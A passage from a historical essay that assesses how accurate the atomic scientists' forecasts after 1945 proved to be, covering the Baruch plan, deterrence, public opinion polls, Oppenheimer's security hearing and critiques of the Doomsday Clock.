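The novelist George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, came closer than Brodie to plainly forecasting what followed. In October 1945 he wrote that the most likely development was "a tacit agreement never to use the atomic bomb against one another". He predicted that two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, would divide the world and remain in a permanent "cold war".

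He expected stability because the bomb was expensive and so hard to make that only three or four countries could manage it, whereas the scientists feared it partly because it was cheap. Both were partly right. A single bomb was cheap, but only for a country that had already paid for the industry behind it, and that expense helped keep the number of nuclear states small.

Orwell was wrong about how the stalemate would affect everyone else. He expected the bomb to rob subject peoples of all power to revolt, and feared an age as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. Over the next thirty years nearly all the European colonies became independent. Vietnamese and Afghan fighters later outlasted the armies of nuclear superpowers. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he also didn't consider what would happen if one of the super-states collapsed. He may not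 have been very confident in his forecast, because he began by remarking on how likely everybody was to be blown to pieces within five years.

Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had advised his country's armed forces during the war, attacked the claim that atomic war would be uniquely destructive. The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948) described his 1948 book as essentially a defense of the Soviet position on international control. That defense depended on his military analysis, because if atomic bombs were not an altogether different kind of weapon, they did not require drastically new politics.

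In *Letters on Blackett's book*, Torrey (1949) compared two estimates of how many atomic bombs it would take to achieve decisive results against the Soviet Union. Blackett, who relied on the American government's own survey of wartime bombing, thought it would take thousands, while the journalist Laurence thought fifty would be enough.

The United States had about fifty atomic bombs in 1948. In May 1949 a secret committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself bring about surrender. At least one contributor to *One World or None* came to agree that even a thousand bombs would not decide a major war on their own. So for the arsenals of the time, Blackett was much closer to the truth than Laurence.

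Other physicists disagreed with Blackett. *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett* (*Scientific American*, 1949) argued that a sudden air attack on military targets would be decisive. *The Bomb and Blackett* accused Blackett of letting his political sympathies warp his reasoning. His sympathies don't show that his arithmetic was wrong, but larger stockpiles and the hydrogen bomb soon put it out of date. When he reprinted the military analysis in *Studies of War* (1962), the two powers had nearly 30,000 bombs between them, enough to destroy each other even by his own standard of thousands.

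### The control plan of 1946

The one serious attempt at international control began on June 14, 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He based much of it on the Barnard group's work. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous plants and control the uranium. Baruch added that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was working.

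Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first outlaw atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. Both countries kept working on atomic weapons. The American navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini in July, and Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor on December 25. On December 30 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The commission gave up in 1948.

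Einstein blamed both the American and Soviet governments. The Americans had refused to renounce first use of the bomb unless other countries accepted their terms, which made those countries more afraid of the United States. But he thought the Soviet leaders would have opposed any supranational authority because they did not believe their system could survive under one.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had solid reasons to refuse the other's terms. Frederick Dunn explained the American reason in his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon*. The more states kept an agreement to give up the bomb, the more a state could gain by cheating, because it would have the only bombs in the world. Inspection was the only promising safeguard, and it would have to be practically infallible. The existing inspection system for narcotics had caught a number of violators, but it hardly worked when a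 national government condoned the violation. The Soviet reason was simpler. Brodie and colleagues had argued before Baruch spoke that Moscow had little reason to accept control until it reached parity, both in bombs and in the ability to make them.

A more generous American offer might have improved relations and perhaps led to some smaller agreement, but it is hard to believe that it would have stopped the Soviet bomb. Stalin had ordered his crash program ten months before Baruch's speech, and effective inspection would have meant letting foreigners travel freely in a country that hid its labor camps. The chance of real control in 1946 was probably very small. The two powers first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in the number of launchers, which fits Brodie's point about parity.

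Governments eventually built a partial system of international control. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civilian nuclear plants in a growing number of countries, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. People who thought the choice was between one world and none did not allow for such an arrangement.

### The scientists begin to accept deterrence

Einstein had accepted part of the case for deterrence by 1947. He wrote that the United States must make and stockpile atomic bombs to deter an atomic attack once another country had them, though "deterrence should be the only purpose of the stockpile". He meant this as a stopgap, and he wanted even the world government to have bombs for the same purpose. Still, the strictest believer in only two outcomes was relying on a third, deterrence, for the time being.

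In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled an early impression that the bomb might end great wars. By 1953 he no longer expected this to happen through agreement. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

After the Soviet thermonuclear test, the *Bulletin*'s editors announced that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" remained before atomic explosions struck midnight for Western civilization, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. But that same year they also expected a prolonged "cold peace" resting on mutual threat. The second forecast was right, and the outcome it described was neither one world nor none.

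### Why the peace has lasted

Deterrence has the best direct evidence. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both made important concessions to avoid a war that both said they feared. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. For more than forty years the two powers competed on every continent without openly sending their armies against each other.

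But the threat of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain when states attacked and when they held back. The Soviet Union had no bomb before 1949, so fear of one did not keep the Americans from attacking it. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, although none of the attackers had the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union may also have avoided war partly because they remembered the Second World War and had no quarrel over each other's territory. There is no way to test whether they would have avoided it without the bomb.

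Luck certainly played a part, as the false alarms suggest. McNamara concluded late in life that luck had prevented a nuclear war in 1962. But luck alone is a poor explanation, since a danger as great as Urey implied would almost certainly have led to war by now. More plausibly, deterrence or something else kept the yearly risk fairly low, and the world was lucky to avoid war despite the risk that remained.

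The explanation most favorable to the scientists is that their warnings frightened people into restraint, which would make "one world or none" a self-defeating forecast. Some evidence supports this for particular measures. When Kennedy asked Americans to support the test ban in July 1963, he spoke of children with leukemia and bone cancer from fallout, a danger that scientists had spent years publicizing. In 1960, Szilard personally urged Khrushchev to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, though the two governments did so only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for one. These measures probably made war a little less likely.

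The evidence that the scientists' campaign had an effect is much weaker for the decision that mattered most, which was not to use the bomb again. Truman stopped further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, before the campaign had begun, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The bombings themselves horrified people. The campaign may have spread that horror and kept it alive, but nobody has measured how much. Einstein didn't think the campaign had worked. In 1947 he wrote that the public had been warned and "to a large extent has dismissed the warning from its consciousness".

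This defense also has a logical problem. The scientists said that nothing short of international control and an end to war would be enough, not merely that governments had to be more careful. States kept their sovereignty and their bombs, so the condition for "none" was met and the forecast can be tested. If fear alone was enough to keep sovereign states from a great war, a third outcome was always possible, and the slogan was wrong to exclude it, even if the scientists deserve credit for the fear.

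A defender can still say that the slogan had no deadline, that deterrence only delays the outcome, and that eighty years of it prove nothing about the next eighty. But a forecast with no deadline can't be scored, and it lacks the urgency that was the reason for using the slogan. The editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* were careful about timing, denying in an early statement quoted by the magazine that they were telling Americans "doomsday is near". The Oak Ridge group did commit themselves on timing, telling the people they wrote to that a world government had to be "set up soon if another war is to be averted". They almost certainly meant another world war, and if so, they were wrong.

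## What the warnings did to the scientists' standing, 1945 to 1972

The atomic scientists' standing seems to have depended much less on the accuracy of their forecasts than on the government's need for scientists and its suspicion of their politics. Their movement had lost most of its influence by 1950, even though news of the Soviet bomb in September 1949 had confirmed one of their main forecasts. Scientists regained influence with the government only after 1957, although the great war that many of them expected had still not come.

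### What the public believed in 1946

In October 1945 only 17 percent of Americans wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the United Nations Security Council, according to a poll cited in Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*. In the same poll, 85 percent approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. In another poll that month, people were asked to name the country's most important problem in the coming year and could give more than one answer. Jobs came first with 42 percent, and 2 percent named controlling the atomic bomb.

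The 17 percent figure is only a starting point for judging the scientists, who were still getting organized that month. The question also asked about the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto, and many of the scientists wanted a stronger authority.

A much fuller survey followed in 1946. A committee of the Social Science Research Council proposed it, and the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation funded it through Cornell University. It combined ordinary polling with longer, intensive interviews. Researchers carried out one round in June and another in August, before and after the Navy's July bomb tests at Bikini. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reported the poll and interview results, and Eberhart (1947) summarized the interviews for readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

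Ninety-eight percent of people had heard of the atomic bomb, but a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as general as "to work for peace". Many of those who did know misunderstood the proposal to give the UN control of the bomb. They thought it meant handing the secret to foreign countries, and they were overwhelmingly against it.

The claim that other countries would soon have the bomb had reached the public. At least a quarter of people would not guess a date, but most of the others expected it fairly soon, and only 2 percent said it would never happen. Far fewer people accepted the claim that there was no defense: a quarter agreed, while well over a third believed that the United States would find a defense before any other country had a bomb. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because both claims have held up and nobody could have checked either one in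 1946.

Eberhart suspected that the press and radio had treated the two questions differently. But the reasons people gave suggested another cause, their immense faith in American science. They argued that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defense, so the scientists' wartime success had made their warning that there was no defense harder to believe.

Half the people surveyed said they were not worried about the bomb, and only a quarter said they were. Just one in seven of the unworried said this was because there was no threat. Most thought the bomb was dangerous but either saw no use in worrying about something they couldn't help or left the problem to the government or the scientists. Those who left it to the scientists evidently trusted them, but the scientists' campaign needed citizens to act.

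Believing the forecast did not lead people to accept the remedy either. Most of those who opposed United Nations control had just told the interviewer that other countries would probably have the bomb fairly soon. Many of them did not connect the two questions. Others thought the bomb helped keep the peace because no government would dare start a war while such a weapon existed. Eberhart regarded this view as a kind of "psychological refuge". Perhaps it was, but it was also close to Brodie's argument about retaliation, and it has proved a more accurate forecast than the scientists' claim that war was nearly certain.

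The Bikini tests seem to have done the scientists less harm than they feared. Drueding calls the tests a minor public relations disaster for the movement because the first bomb immediately sank only two of 73 ships. She thinks that first impression stuck. But the interviews suggest that the public still considered the bomb a weapon in a class of its own, although many people were surprised that more ships had not sunk.

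### The radio campaign and the use of fear

In February 1946, William Higinbotham of the Federation asked the War Advertising Council, an advertising industry body that ran public service campaigns, to promote international control. According to Melillo, the radio announcements began in late summer, too late for the 1946 interviews to show their effect.

Hosts and announcers read the messages on popular programs such as *Quiz Kids* and Bob Hope's show. This was sensible, since 85 percent of the people in Eberhart's survey had a working radio but fewer than four in ten listened to programs about world affairs. The messages themselves were less well chosen. One in September told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups, because their vote might someday help decide whether atomic energy was used for war or peace. Another, in November, warned them that ignorance was a keg of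 dynamite and they were sitting on it.

Melillo thinks the campaign failed largely because it never told individuals what they could do to bring about international control. The scientists also disagreed among themselves, and they could not raise enough money for a pamphlet to go with the announcements.

Some of the movement's printed material did suggest things to do. Drueding describes a leaflet, *Education for Survival*, that had sold thirty thousand copies by June 1946. It encouraged readers to hold community forums and tell their congressmen to find a way to banish war. Its publisher, the National Committee on Atomic Information, was tax-exempt and did not push an explicit policy. A leaflet that did might not have helped much, though. The American government had proposed international control at the United Nations in June, before the radio campaign began. Americans who agreed with the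 scientists could ask for better terms, but they could do nothing about Stalin's refusal.

Boyer argues in *Fallout* (1998) that the scientists' campaign failed and even helped build support for the arms race they were trying to prevent.

The scientists used fear deliberately. Urey opened a January 1946 article in *Collier's* with "I write this to frighten you". The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and to include some science incidentally. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary attack in which a radioactive mist over New York left 389,101 people dead or missing.

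The campaigners expected frightened people to demand control of the bomb. Instead, Boyer argues, most Americans came to believe that having more and bigger bombs than anyone else would keep them safe, and in 1950 they overwhelmingly supported the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Boyer, who had taken part in the nuclear-freeze campaign of the 1980s, first published this argument in 1986 as a warning to fellow activists.

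He also has credible support from Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, who had been prominent in the campaign. In January 1951 Rabinowitch wrote that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out. Others had objected much earlier. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what nations could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that people were becoming deaf to the shouting. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that two years of horror stories had made it harder to think.

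The scientists probably did not frighten the country as much as Boyer's argument requires. Half the people interviewed in 1946 were not worried at all, although the campaign continued after that. By January 1950 the Soviet bomb had given Americans an obvious reason to want bigger weapons, whether or not they had read Urey.

Boyer's account of the 1950s also suggests that frightening the public sometimes works. He says public alarm about fallout, which scientists had helped to raise, was crucial to the political pressure for the 1963 test ban. The fallout campaign had two advantages over the 1946 campaign. Scientists could measure fallout, and governments could end most of it just by stopping atmospheric tests. In 1946 the scientists had tried to frighten people about a future war, and their proposed remedy required governments to give up some of their sovereignty.

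### Congress and Truman

The scientists had their greatest success with officials before anyone could check their forecasts. By December 1945 they had helped defeat the May-Johnson bill, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Boyer thinks the law created only the appearance of civilian control, but it was much closer to what the scientists wanted than the May-Johnson bill was.

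Truman was much less impressed by Oppenheimer, the most famous of them. On October 25, 1945, by Melillo's account, Truman told him that he thought the Soviets would never develop a bomb. Oppenheimer was so taken aback that he said he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later told Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in his office again, and in May 1946 he was still calling Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Truman's forecast was wrong and Oppenheimer was right to reject it, but the president remembered only the remark about blood.

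Melillo believes that this meeting cost the United States "a sane nuclear policy" and drove the scientists to appeal to the public. Both claims seem exaggerated. By then Stalin had ordered his crash program, and the scientists were organizing against the May-Johnson bill.

Truman's contempt did not end Oppenheimer's influence either. Oppenheimer dominated the panel whose report became the basis for the American control plan. At the end of 1946 Truman appointed him to the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission on science, and he became the committee's chairman. He was still chairman in April 1948, when he wrote that the Soviet Union would not have atomic weapons for a long time. That forecast was wrong, but he kept the post for the next few years.

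### How people received the Soviet test

Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23, 1949. TIME quoted Urey as saying, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." The magazine called some of the early guesses about timing "remarkably accurate" and gave Seitz and Bethe's estimate of five years as its example.

TIME had been much more critical in 1947, when it remarked that the Emergency Committee barely examined whether world government was politically realistic, and that Einstein's estimate of the dead "seemed to be argument enough". The 1949 article praised the scientists' technical judgment and did not revisit their politics.

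British praise was more qualified. The Spectator's *Moscow and the Bomb* (1949) acknowledged that scientists in both countries had never doubted that the Russians would have a bomb within the next three or four years, but added that nobody had expected one yet.

The *Bulletin*'s editors moved the clock on their cover, which showed how close they thought the world was to catastrophe, from seven minutes to midnight to three minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) praised Langmuir's forecast of about three years and noted that military intelligence had evidently done worse. It also admitted that in the first few days nearly everyone, "including the FAS", had taken the news as confirmation of their own previous views.

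They said the news had brought little surprise to the Federation's members, but they also called the Soviet program "unexpectedly successful". Some members had probably expected a Soviet bomb, but not so soon.

The newsletter described several reactions. Some people wanted bigger bombs, a larger air force and tougher diplomacy. Others wanted to reopen talks on the American control plan, hoping that the Russians, who now had atomic property of their own, would be more willing to agree. The columnist Walter Lippmann and a few others thought the United States had to reconsider both the plan and its foreign policy.

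The scientists' forecast was compatible with all of these policies. The Soviet bomb showed that they had judged Soviet abilities better than Groves had, but not that their remedy would work. The bomb also made the remedy harder to promote because, as the Federation recognized, the plan's chief attraction for Moscow had been the American offer to give up a monopoly that no longer existed.

Officials who had made worse forecasts suffered little. Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, said his agency had been off by only a "few months". Some members of Congress did not accept this, according to Burr, but Hillenkoetter stayed in his job for another year.

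### The hydrogen bomb

The government now had to decide whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb. On October 30, 1949, Oppenheimer's committee advised against a crash program. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. This was a good forecast, since the first full test came three years later. Its objections were mainly moral and political, and Oppenheimer later insisted that the advice was not based on doubts about feasibility.

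Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another Nobel prizewinning physicist, signed a minority report. They called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". On January 31, 1950, Truman decided to go ahead with it.

Truman rejected the advice of his official committee, but not that of scientists as a whole, who were divided. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how most of the leading figures changed their positions, contrary to the usual story of two fixed camps.

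| Scientist | During the war | Late 1945 | Autumn 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Against, even if the Soviets built one |
| Fermi | For | Against | Against, unless the Soviets built one |
| Lawrence | For | Against | For |
| Teller | For | For | For |

Oppenheimer and Fermi had also gone back to supporting the work by 1947, so by the autumn of 1949 each had changed position three times. Circumstances had changed too, and advisers can reasonably change their minds. But an official who remembered their earlier advice had a reason to discount their latest advice, whatever he thought of their forecasts.

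The Soviet test also strengthened the case for the hydrogen bomb. According to Galison and Bernstein, the weapon became a major issue among American scientists only after the test, when some advisers proposed a crash program. Teller warned that the United States might fall dangerously behind. For years the atomic scientists had told officials not to underestimate Soviet physicists, and any official who now believed them had good reason to fear a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The accuracy of those warnings probably hurt the scientists who opposed the weapon in this debate.

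### Oppenheimer's hearing

Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb did him much more harm than his forecast of 1948. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission challenged his security clearance. The letter of charges concerned his loyalty and reliability, not the accuracy of his predictions. *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (Oppenheimer, 1954) quotes it as raising the question of whether employing him as a consultant would "endanger the common defense and security".

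The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had come to distrust Oppenheimer deeply. McMillan (2018) argues in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that Strauss regarded Oppenheimer's call for a public debate on nuclear policy as sabotage. Strauss became convinced that Oppenheimer's views came from sympathy for communism. Oppenheimer's left-wing associations in the 1930s then gave Strauss the opportunity to start the proceedings.

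The 1948 letter came up at the hearing in the spring of 1954, and Oppenheimer conceded that it had been a bad guess. A critic could use the letter to suggest that he had been complacent about the Soviet Union, but it could also help his defense. His opponents suspected him of obstructing the system for long-range detection of foreign nuclear tests. If he really did not expect a Soviet test for a long time, he had an innocent reason for not treating detection as urgent. There was little evidence for the suspicion. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, the commission's lawyers dropped a senior Air Force officer from their witness list after he conceded that there was no evidence of sabotage.

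Groves also testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules then in force. The board treated Groves as an authority on security, although his forecast of the Soviet bomb had been wrong by more than a decade. It found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed, four to one. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the Manhattan Project, was the only commissioner to vote for him.

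### Why the loyalty investigations hide the effect of forecasting

Oppenheimer's case was the best known, but scientists had come under political suspicion much earlier. Drueding reports that in the summer of 1946 the scientists' own education committee fired its head, Daniel Melcher, apparently to remove any communist influence. From 1947, many scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing politics had difficulty getting security clearances. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Edward Condon, who had contributed to *One World or None*, of associating with spies. Investigators never proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

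The timing makes it hard to measure how forecasting affected the scientists' standing. They began losing influence before the Soviet test, when their main forecast had not yet come true or failed, so inaccuracy can't have been the cause. When the test proved them right, the investigations were getting worse. On September 30, 1949, a week after Truman announced the test, the House committee released a report accusing the physicist Joseph Weinberg of passing information about the bomb to a communist official. The spy trials soon followed. Any credit the scientists earned for being right came as many Americans were starting to see physicists as possible traitors.

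Comparing individual scientists doesn't solve the problem. Investigators looked for left-wing associations and unpopular political views, both of which were more likely among scientists who campaigned for international control. Many of these scientists had also expected an early Soviet bomb, so if those with accurate forecasts lost influence more often than others, their politics could easily explain it.

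*Containing science*, a study of scientists who opposed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, reports that the government sometimes questioned the loyalty of those who gave moral reasons for ending the arms race. It countered technical reasons by promoting the technical objections of scientists who favored the weapons. Laymen had trouble seeing through this second method because they couldn't judge which experts were right. A good record of the experts' forecasts might have helped them choose, but there is little sign that anyone kept one.

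### Recovery after Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The following month President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser. He also moved an existing group of advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Rabi and Bethe served on it although they had opposed the hydrogen bomb, but Oppenheimer did not get his security clearance back.

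Scientists regained their access because the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in technology and Eisenhower wanted advice that did not come from the armed services. By then, their 1940s forecasts had been right for eight years without restoring that access. It helped that the new advisers worked mostly in private and answered the president's questions, whereas the movement of 1946 had tried to pressure the government publicly.

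The scientists' access to government had some results, although *Containing science* describes their dissent as consistently defeated. Advisers such as George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner worked for restraint from within, and the test ban of 1963 was at least a partial success.

Public opinion of physicists also improved. The National Opinion Research Center asked Americans in 1947 to rate the standing of 90 occupations, and researchers repeated the survey in 1963. Nuclear physicists rose from 86 points out of 100 to 92, which moved them from eighteenth place to a tie for third, behind Supreme Court justices and physicians. In 1947 about half of the people asked could not rate them.

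The physicists' six-point gain in prestige was real, but it probably had little to do with forecasting. Between the two surveys chemists rose by three points and biologists by four, though neither group was famous for predictions about the bomb. More than half of the physicists' gain could therefore reflect a higher opinion of science in general. A high rating for an occupation is also a poor measure of credibility, since people can admire physicists without trusting them to choose a foreign policy.

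### The inquiry of 1971

The scientists' opposition to missile defense was the last major test of their standing in this period. In 1969 George Rathjens, Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg were among the opponents of Safeguard, the Nixon administration's plan to protect American missiles. The administration argued that by the mid-1970s a Soviet attack could destroy nearly all the American missiles in their silos. Rathjens calculated that about a quarter would survive without Safeguard. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported the plan, put the figure at about 5 percent.

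Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to look into the opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics to analyze practical decisions, and the society had many military analysts as members. In September 1971, its committee reported that it largely agreed with Wohlstetter about the calculations and had found the opponents' analyses often misleading or factually wrong.

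The report was controversial even within the society. Critics objected that the committee had acted on a complaint from one side and concentrated on the other side's mistakes. Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner had refused to take part because they did not think the society had the right to judge them. The inquiry also did not settle whether Safeguard would work, which was the question that mattered most to the Senate.

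The committee's 1971 review is the closest thing in this history to a formal check on what scientists had told the government, and it deserves some credit for examining actual numbers. But the committee checked only the experts' calculations. It could hardly have checked whether their forecasts came true, because the dispute concerned the mid-1970s. Both sides assumed a large force of Soviet SS-9 missiles with several accurate warheads each. The Soviet Union stopped at about 300 SS-9s and never gave them independently aimed warheads, although newer missiles made the threat more serious later in the decade. Wohlstetter may have calculated more accurately than Rathjens, but the attack they were arguing about was not one the Soviet Union could have carried out by the mid-1970s.

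In January 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee. Some of its current and former members had publicly opposed him on missile defense and on a plan for a supersonic airliner. Their opposition probably harmed them more than any mistaken forecast did.

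## How the record has been judged since

Later writers have cited different parts of the atomic scientists' record. People who worry about nuclear proliferation cite the Franck Report as a warning that came true, while people who think the danger is exaggerated cite Einstein and C. P. Snow as having predicted disasters that never happened.

### The Franck Report, Einstein and Snow

Sixty years after Franck's group finished its memorandum, Vaynman (2005) called it "a prescient warning of proliferation dangers" in *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). She credited the group with seeing that secrecy would not protect the United States and that a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack. The group had also identified nuclear material as the bottleneck for anyone who wanted a bomb. It suggested rationing uranium ore and tracking what became of it, and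 international inspectors later based much of their work on such accounting.

Most of this praise is deserved. But Vaynman was generous when she also wrote that the group had clearly foreseen the proliferation problems of 2005. By then people were worried about North Korea, Iran and terrorists, while the group's most precise forecasts were about how soon other nations could catch up with the United States. She left out its early date for parity and its rejection of deterrence. Officials ignored the report's advice, which also helps its reputation because nobody can blame the advice for what followed.

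The political scientist John Mueller has made the fullest case against the forecasters. His *Atomic Obsession* (2010) opens with a list of nuclear disasters that experts predicted and that did not happen. His later article, the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, names more of the forecasters. Mueller treats all the forecasts as failures, but by this report's rules only two of these six are clearly wrong.

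| Forecaster | Forecast, as Mueller reports it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1946 | "We thus drift toward unparalleled catastrophe" | Not scoreable, because it has no date or probability |
| Bertrand Russell, 1951 | By the end of the century, the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or world government | Wrong |
| Snow, 1960 | Several nuclear weapons certain to go off within ten years | Void, because of a condition Mueller leaves out |
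| A CIA director, before China's first test | Nuclear war "almost inevitable" once China has the bomb | Not scoreable, because it has no date |
| A scientist, 1974 | A nuclear explosion that kills many people every four or five years | Wrong |
| Hans Morgenthau, political scientist, 1979 | The world moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war | Not scoreable, because it has no date |

Russell made an exception, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", but the long standoff between armed rivals that followed doesn't qualify, because Orwell had described one in print six years earlier. The 1974 forecast was wrong by a wide margin. At one lethal explosion every five years, about ten should have happened by now, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 30,000.

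Mueller quotes Snow's certainty but omits his condition that governments reach no agreement on tests. A reader of either work would think Snow had made an unconditional prediction, which makes him look worse than he should.

Of these six, only Einstein certainly belonged to the scientists' campaign of 1946. The list is therefore better evidence that many kinds of experts exaggerated the danger than that the atomic scientists were unusually bad forecasters. Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses* argues that the experts who favored nuclear weapons were also repeatedly wrong about what the weapons would do for their owners.

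Mueller argues that either we have been the luckiest people in history or the risks were overstated. But a steady risk of 1 percent a year would still be alarming, and getting this far at that risk would have taken no extraordinary luck. Mueller is more convincing about proliferation. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Future That Never Came* also recalls that the spread of the bomb to many countries once seemed inevitable. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a claim-by-claim check of Mueller's book, guesses that he gives too little credit to measures against proliferation but is closer to right than the people who carry them out.

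Jervis remarked in *Or: how I learned to stop worrying*, his review of the book, that the most startling thing about our era is that we are still here. People disagree about what that proves. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that anyone can put a meaningful number on the danger. In a passage quoted by *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, he writes that a probability for a very rare event is essentially a "readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". That is true of one person's estimate on one day, but decades of outcomes can discredit some estimates.

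### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still issues a warning every year with its clock. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the magazine's cover in 1947 and put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, as she later said, "it suited my eye". Rabinowitch, the editor, then moved the hands as he saw fit after talking to advisers. After his death in 1973, the job passed to a board of experts, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*.

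The hands of the Doomsday Clock have moved 27 times, 19 toward midnight and eight away from it. They were furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their arsenals. In January 2026 the board set them at 85 seconds, the closest yet. The announcement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), names Einstein and Oppenheimer as founders of the magazine, but a group called the Atomic Scientists of Chicago started it.

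Critics object that nobody can score the Clock's accuracy. It gives no date for midnight, and even its most optimistic setting, in 1991, was only 17 minutes away. The distance from midnight also has no fixed meaning, since the Clock is now at 85 seconds, a twelfth of the 1991 distance, but the board does not claim that the world is twelve times as dangerous. The editors have also widened what the Clock measures, adding climate change in 2007 and bioterrorism and artificial intelligence in 2015, according to The New York Review of Books. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the movement since then reflects nuclear weapons.

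The *Bulletin* replies that the Clock is a judgment, not a calculation. The Walrus quotes its explanation that the board asks whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the interviewee says the experts have to set aside all nuance and decide whether things are getting better or worse. The Nation Thailand's *Doomsday Clock* also says the Clock predicts neither a date nor an inevitable collapse. However, UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), from the university where the magazine began, describes the Clock as showing how much time humanity has left to avert catastrophe. Many readers probably take it that way, since a countdown usually shows the time remaining.

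The reply also applies better to the Clock's hands than to the statements published with them. In 2017 the board repeated its earlier warning that the probability of global catastrophe was "very high". In 2020 it said the international security situation was more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. Both are claims about the world that can be right or wrong, even if nobody can easily check them.

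One rough check is to see where the hands stood during the best-known near misses.

| Near miss | Minutes to midnight at the time |
|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 7 |
| Simulated attack on American screens, November 1979 | 9 |
| Faulty computer chip, 1980 | 7 |
| Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer, autumn 1983 | 4 |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | 17 |

This isn't much of a record for a danger gauge, though the comparison is a little unfair. A computer chip can fail in quiet times as easily as in tense ones, and a false alarm is less dangerous when the person who receives it has no reason to expect an attack. Missing the Cuban crisis is harder to excuse, because the crisis grew out of the hostility that the editors were trying to judge. It was over in less than two weeks, too fast for a magazine cover to reflect it, and the editors next moved the hands in 1963, back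 to twelve minutes to midnight.

The Clock gets a lot of attention. A skeptical columnist, in Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, told readers that they almost certainly did not read the *Bulletin*, but that every move of the hand made headlines around the world. It is less clear what people take from those headlines. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who took the title of a 1981 BBC lecture from the Clock, told his audience that the hand had advanced six minutes that January, when it had moved three, from seven minutes to midnight to four.

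Research suggests that frightening messages in general have some effect. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totaling more than 27,000 people, and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by about 0.29 of a standard deviation on average, a modest effect. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. But the studies mostly concerned things like health, where a person can act alone, while most of the remedies in the *Bulletin*'s 2026 statement are for governments to carry out, such as reopening talks on nuclear arsenals.

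### Sagan and the Kuwaiti oil fires

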